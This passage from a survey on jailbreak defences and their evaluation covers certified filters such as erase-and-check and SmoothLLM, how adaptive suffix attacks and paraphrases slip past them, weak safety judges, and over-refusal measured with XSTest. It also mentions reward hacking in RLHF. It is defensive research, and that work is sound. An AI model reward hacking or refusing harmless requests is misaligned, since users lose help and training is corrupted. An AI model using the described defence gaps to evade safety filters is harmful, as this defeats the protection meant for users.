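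The grouping step causes a similar problem. The proof limits how far an attack can shift the vote over all copies, but CluCERT counts only the votes in the largest group. If the two largest groups hold 52% and 48% of the copies, an attack that affects a few percent of the copies can make the second group the largest and so replace every vote that counts. The reported sizes are better read as estimates than guarantees.

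### Erase-and-check

Developers who want to block harmful requests only need a guarantee that harmful prompts won't pass as safe, because attackers have no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this to get a much simpler proof. Its procedure, erase-and-check, takes any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe and runs it on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

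If the filter flags a prompt P, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag P followed by any sequence of at most d tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is P itself. This guarantee holds however the attacker found the sequence, and it holds with certainty if the filter is deterministic. The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which was 92% for Llama 2 and 100% on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a small encoder that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

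Covering more kinds of insertion quickly becomes expensive. For a prompt of 50 tokens, the number of filter calls is:

| What the attacker may add | Filter calls |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 20,876 |

With DistilBERT on one data-centre graphics card, checking each prompt took 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) criticised filtering a prompt's substrings because the amount of computation grows with the prompt's length. This criticism applies to blocks and scattered tokens, but for added endings the number of calls depends only on d.

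Every extra call adds another chance of a false alarm. If each call wrongly flagged a safe text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 21 calls would flag 2% of safe prompts and 811 calls would flag 56%. Shortening a prompt can also make a harmless question look dangerous, as when "How do I kill a Python process?" loses its last words. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts too, and it labelled at least 98% of safe prompts correctly in every setting they report. Llama 2, without such training, labelled 97% correctly in the setting that covers added endings, but its accuracy fell quickly in the setting where the attacker can insert a block anywhere.

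A filter that flags everything would have 100% certified accuracy, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the certificate. Kumar and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on prompts written by ChatGPT, which are probably easier to recognize as harmless than requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. The certificate also doesn't protect against a rewording of the harmful request that the filter misses, or against an addition longer than d tokens.

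Faster versions check only some of the shortened prompts and have no guarantee. One checked a random 30% and still caught more than 90% of prompts with suffixes found by gradient search.

### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, protects the chatbot's answers instead of filtering its prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and has the chatbot answer all of them. A judge sorts the answers into harmful and harmless, and SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the larger group. The user therefore gets a harmless answer unless most of the answers were harmful.

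This works because suffixes from automatic searches are fragile. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small share of a suffix's characters often reduced its success rate by more than a factor of ten. They turned this into an assumption, calling a suffix k-unstable if it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of s characters, of which the defence changes M in total, the probability that one copy gets a harmless answer is then

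p = Σ C(s, i)·C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i ≥ k

The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies get harmless answers. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes and k = 8, p is 86%. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.9% of the time.

The calculation is correct, but it provides a guarantee only if someone knows k for the particular attack. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing certificate does not require this knowledge, because its proof covers every attack within the radius.

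*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. Attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero. For one kind of change on Llama 2, the fitted curve gives about 10% success after ten changed characters and never falls below 4%. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that a suffix succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. This multiplies the sum above by 1 − ε. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, p is at least 93% in the same example.

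Their remedy also has a gap, because the assumption applies to each suffix separately, but they estimate ε from the average success rate over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive almost any change and the rest always fail. The average success rate is 5%, but the defence always fails against those suffixes, however many copies it uses. With ten copies, the formula would give a defence success rate above 99.9%, whereas the true rate would be 95%.

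Kumarappan and Mehrotra also exclude attackers who adapt the suffix to the random copies. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted an adaptive version of the gradient search in tests, but the certificate does not cover this. Random character changes are less likely to break jailbreaks written in ordinary language, since a person or a chatbot can understand text despite typing errors.

SmoothLLM requires no retraining, but the model must generate N answers for every prompt. On harmless prompts, it worsens answers more than it causes refusals. If it changes 10% of the characters, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error, and the user receives an answer to the garbled text. Robey and colleagues describe the loss in performance on four benchmarks as modest but not negligible.

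### What to certify in free text

All these methods depend on a short list of possible outcomes, such as a classifier's labels, the final number in a mathematics problem, or a judge's yes or no. Two good answers to an open question rarely match word for word, so a vote over whole answers has no winner and there is no label for an attack to change. Certifying the judge's verdict avoids this problem, but the guarantee covers only the verdict and doesn't correct the judge if it misses a harmful answer.

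The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A paraphrase may replace every token of a request, which is far more than masking can cover. A certificate for one-word changes to a mathematics problem also covers changing a 5 to a 6, which makes the certified answer wrong. Zeng and colleagues define an attack as a change that preserves meaning, but their proof doesn't use this condition, so it covers such changes too. Tramèr and colleagues studied these invariance errors in images, and in text, changing a single word is enough to cause one.

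### Random changes and reward models

Some recent work certifies something easier than resistance to attackers. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as typing errors or a different layout. They found that such changes often shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction. For a model output that changes by at most γ per unit of change in its input, they prove that random changes move it by less than

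C + cγ·√(2n·log(2m/φ))

on all m prompts in a set, with probability at least 1 − φ. Here C is the largest average shift on any of the prompts, n is the number of input values, and each value changes independently by at most c. (They also give versions that drop these assumptions.)

The first term is often easy to reduce. If the average shift lies between 1 and 3 on every prompt, subtracting 2 from the output lowers C from 3 to 1. This correction needs no correct labels and no extra runs when the model is in use, but it also lowers the output by 2 on unaltered prompts. If the shift is −3 on some prompts and +3 on others, subtracting a constant can't lower C. The experiments used classification tasks and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The certificate doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose typing errors at random.

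*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) certifies a step in training. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. The chatbot may learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change for an answer's score to cross the average.

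If the score is a weighted sum of features h and only the weights may change, the smallest such change has length

|A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the answer's score minus the average for its group and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. An answer that scores 0.2 above average has a radius of 0.2 if its features lie at a distance of 1 from the average, but only 0.05 at a distance of 4. Training then multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/radius. With ε = 0.04, the two answers keep 80% and 20% of their influence, and an answer whose radius is below ε pushes training the other way.

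On two benchmarks, one for summarising posts and one for following instructions, this method had a higher win rate than the alternatives in most settings, as judged by a separate reward model. The radius is exact for changes to the last layer's weights, but it doesn't cover errors in the features or changes to the text. A reward model can also be wrong about an answer with a large radius.

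## Checking a robustness claim about a language model

Suppose a developer tests a newly trained chatbot on 40 harmful requests and reports that three jailbreak attacks failed on all of them. For an image classifier, we could ask for its accuracy under AutoAttack and compare that with other models' accuracy. Language models have no comparable standard test, so we have to check how the developer obtained the result.

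### Why there is no AutoAttack for language models

AutoAttack relies on a bounded set of inputs, gradients that lead to errors, and a program that can recognise a wrong label. It also runs on a fixed model that other researchers can download. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field lost most of these advantages when it moved to language models.

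Jailbreaks have no counterpart to the norm ball, since the attacker may write any prompt. But a prompt that produces harmful text doesn't always reveal a weakness. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it gains nothing, because they already had the text.

The search for attacks is also weaker for language models. Rando and colleagues describe existing searches over tokens as close to random. Most of them need a lot of compute and maximise the probability that the model begins with a compliant phrase, which doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. The best attacks often come from human experts, so a failed automatic search is weak evidence of robustness.

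Harm has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful. Companies also update closed models without notice and put filters around them, so two researchers who test the same chatbot a month apart may be testing different systems.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on images, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that users can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the chatbot must never say. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think worst-case robustness has barely improved. For scientific progress, they recommend studying narrower, formal problems, such as limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length.

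### Identify the threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide from the image era, points out that what harm an adversary can do, and how, depends on the application. For a chatbot, we need to know whether the attacker can only send messages or can also change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), write the start of the answer, or retrain the model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, doesn't let attackers change the system prompt or write the start of the answer. A good result under these rules is weak evidence that a model with public weights is robust, because its users can do both.

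A robustness claim also applies only to the kinds of requests tested. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note that the usual collections consist mostly of short, single-turn requests in English, so they don't cover long conversations or other languages.

Some requests used to test jailbreaks aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the 160 requests behind one large comparison of jailbreaks. Of the ten listed under political activities, they found only one that a chatbot clearly could not answer without breaking OpenAI's policy. Other requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

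### Look for adaptive attacks

Developers commonly test a defence against jailbreaks on a fixed collection of jailbreaks that worked on an earlier model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, got past many published defences.

The defence tests in *JailbreakBench* have a similar weakness, because they reuse prompts that worked on the undefended model. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

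Several attacks can also amount to little more than one test. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same compliant opening. It remained vulnerable when another language model rewrote the request. If the three attacks in our example all aim for an opening that the chatbot learned to avoid in training, we learn little from their failure about how the chatbot would handle a different kind of attack.

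### Compare the search budgets

An attack's budget is the number of queries, the time or the computation it may use. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal budgets or at equal success rates, because most papers report only the setting that gave the highest success rate within the available resources. A curve of success rate against budget is more useful than a single success rate.

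Small details of the set-up can change the measured attack success rate as much as the defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests with a system prompt, and on 47% without one. If a new defence appears to lower attack success by ten points, differences in set-up could therefore explain the whole drop.

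### Count the requests and the answers

If an attack succeeds on a share p of all such requests, the chance that it fails on 40 random ones is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. Forty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the attack fails on all of 100 requests, the bound falls to 3.0%, and it drops below 1% after about 300 straight failures.

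Results in the middle of the range are even less certain. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%. They found that some papers tested only 40 requests and that few papers reported such intervals. They also make the case for small test sets, which save a lot of computation and are sufficient when the effect is large. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack nearly always works, but too few to show that it almost never does.

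The number of answers per request matters too. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample their tokens at random, and a user can ask again. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At 0.1% per answer, it takes 1,000 answers to reach the same 63%.

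An average over requests can't replace this calculation. An average success rate of 1% per answer could mean that every request has a 1% chance, so 100 samples per request would succeed on about 63% of requests. It could also mean that the model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, so more sampling would change nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that on Llama 2, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with more random sampling because more requests had a small chance of success.

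Comparing a single-answer rate with a best-of-many rate is therefore meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG, but the new attack had 392 answers per request and GCG had one. Even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers.

They also sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request in the 160-request collection, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the 83% must come from requests that were never harmful, but a new attack should still have to beat repeated sampling of the unaltered requests.

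### Take the union over attacks

In 2024, four attacks in *JailbreakBench* succeeded on 0%, 3%, 0% and 90% of requests to Llama-2. The average is 23%, but an attacker who can choose among them would use the fourth and succeed on 90%. The share of requests that at least one attack breaks is between 90% and 93%.

A tester can lower the average success rate by adding weak attacks. Adding four more that always fail would bring it down to 12%, although the model would be no safer. Adding attacks can't lower the union, but a union over three attacks isn't comparable with one over ten, so the report has to list the attacks used.

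### Check the judge

Combining the results of several attacks or sampling many answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently of each other, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. The attack then counts as a success even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, obtained from four open models using five attack methods, including plain requests. The judges did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Adjusting the threshold for classifying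 an answer as harmful did not solve the problem.

These figures apply only to answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This left out the plain refusals that judges find easy, and it means the labels can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers that judge missed. Chao and colleagues found much better agreement on 300 examples that included clearly harmless ones. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with experts on about 90% of the 300, and the judge that scored 45% and 58% above agreed on 78%. The 2026 study did not test large general-purpose models as judges. Its figures still matter, because flagged answers count as successes and errors on them directly affect the reported rates.

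In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's errors. The correction multiplies each reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. This calculation suits a test that stops at the first flagged answer. If the judge instead flags ten answers to the same request and its precision is 25%, the chance that at least one is harmful is 94%, provided the judge's errors are independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request.

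Judges can also be biased for or against a particular model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one answer per request, the expected success rate is

t·a + f·(1 − a)

where a is the true rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two chatbots both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each one's answers. With t = 76% and f = 16%, the first appears to have a rate of 46%. With t = 90% and f = 30%, the second appears to have a rate of 60%. The chatbots are equally safe, and the judge causes the whole difference.

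Judge models are often biased. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on over five million answers and found that their success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models which of two sources was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. A defence that teaches a model to apologise may therefore look safer than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence also has an unfair advantage if it filters answers with a model similar to the judge, because it will block the answers the judge would flag and miss those the judge would miss.

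Using several judges helps only partly. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, panels were more robust but were still affected by wording. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. In our example, three attacks on 40 requests produce 120 answers if each attack gets one try, so the developer could read them all. Checking only the flagged answers would not help, because the risk in this example is that the judge missed harmful ones.

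### Test harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every request would also withstand all three attacks. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defences report only capability benchmarks, which can fail to detect a large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the most common test for over-refusal. It has 25 safe questions of each of ten types, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as asking how to kill "a person" instead of "a Python process". The unsafe questions are needed because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe ones.

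Two people read each answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes answers that first refuse and then help. They agreed on at least 93.8% of the answers from each model. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused 21.6%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Although these results date from 2023, they show that a score depends on the system prompt and on how the tester counts partial refusals. Safety and over-refusal tests must therefore use the same system prompt.

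*XSTest* is also small, and every question is a single English sentence. If a model answers half of the 250 safe questions, the 95% interval for its answer rate is about 6 percentage points either way. Within one type of question, each question changes the rate by 4 points. Larger tests would be easy to run, since each harmless request needs only one answer and no attack.

### Shared tools and their limits

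Public toolkits make some of these checks easier. *HarmBench* (2024) collected requests, attacks and a trained judge in one framework, and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. *JailbreakBench* has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. It also publishes submitted attack prompts so that others can repeat the test. By default, it uses greedy decoding and stops each answer after 150 tokens, so it misses harmful content that appears only with repeated sampling or after the cutoff.

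*AdversariaLLM* (2025) fills several of these gaps. It includes 12 attacks, tests of over-refusal and repeated sampling, and a companion package with 13 judges. It records queries, time and computation, separating those used to find a prompt from those used to sample answers. It also rejects token sequences that no typed text could produce, which some earlier tools had counted as valid attacks. This change and other corrections to how the tools split text into tokens raised the success rate of an unchanged attack by up to 28% on some models. Results from older code may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

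Its attacks currently run mainly on models with public weights, and it doesn't directly support defences that wrap around a model, such as SmoothLLM. Running all 12 attacks also doesn't replace an adaptive test.
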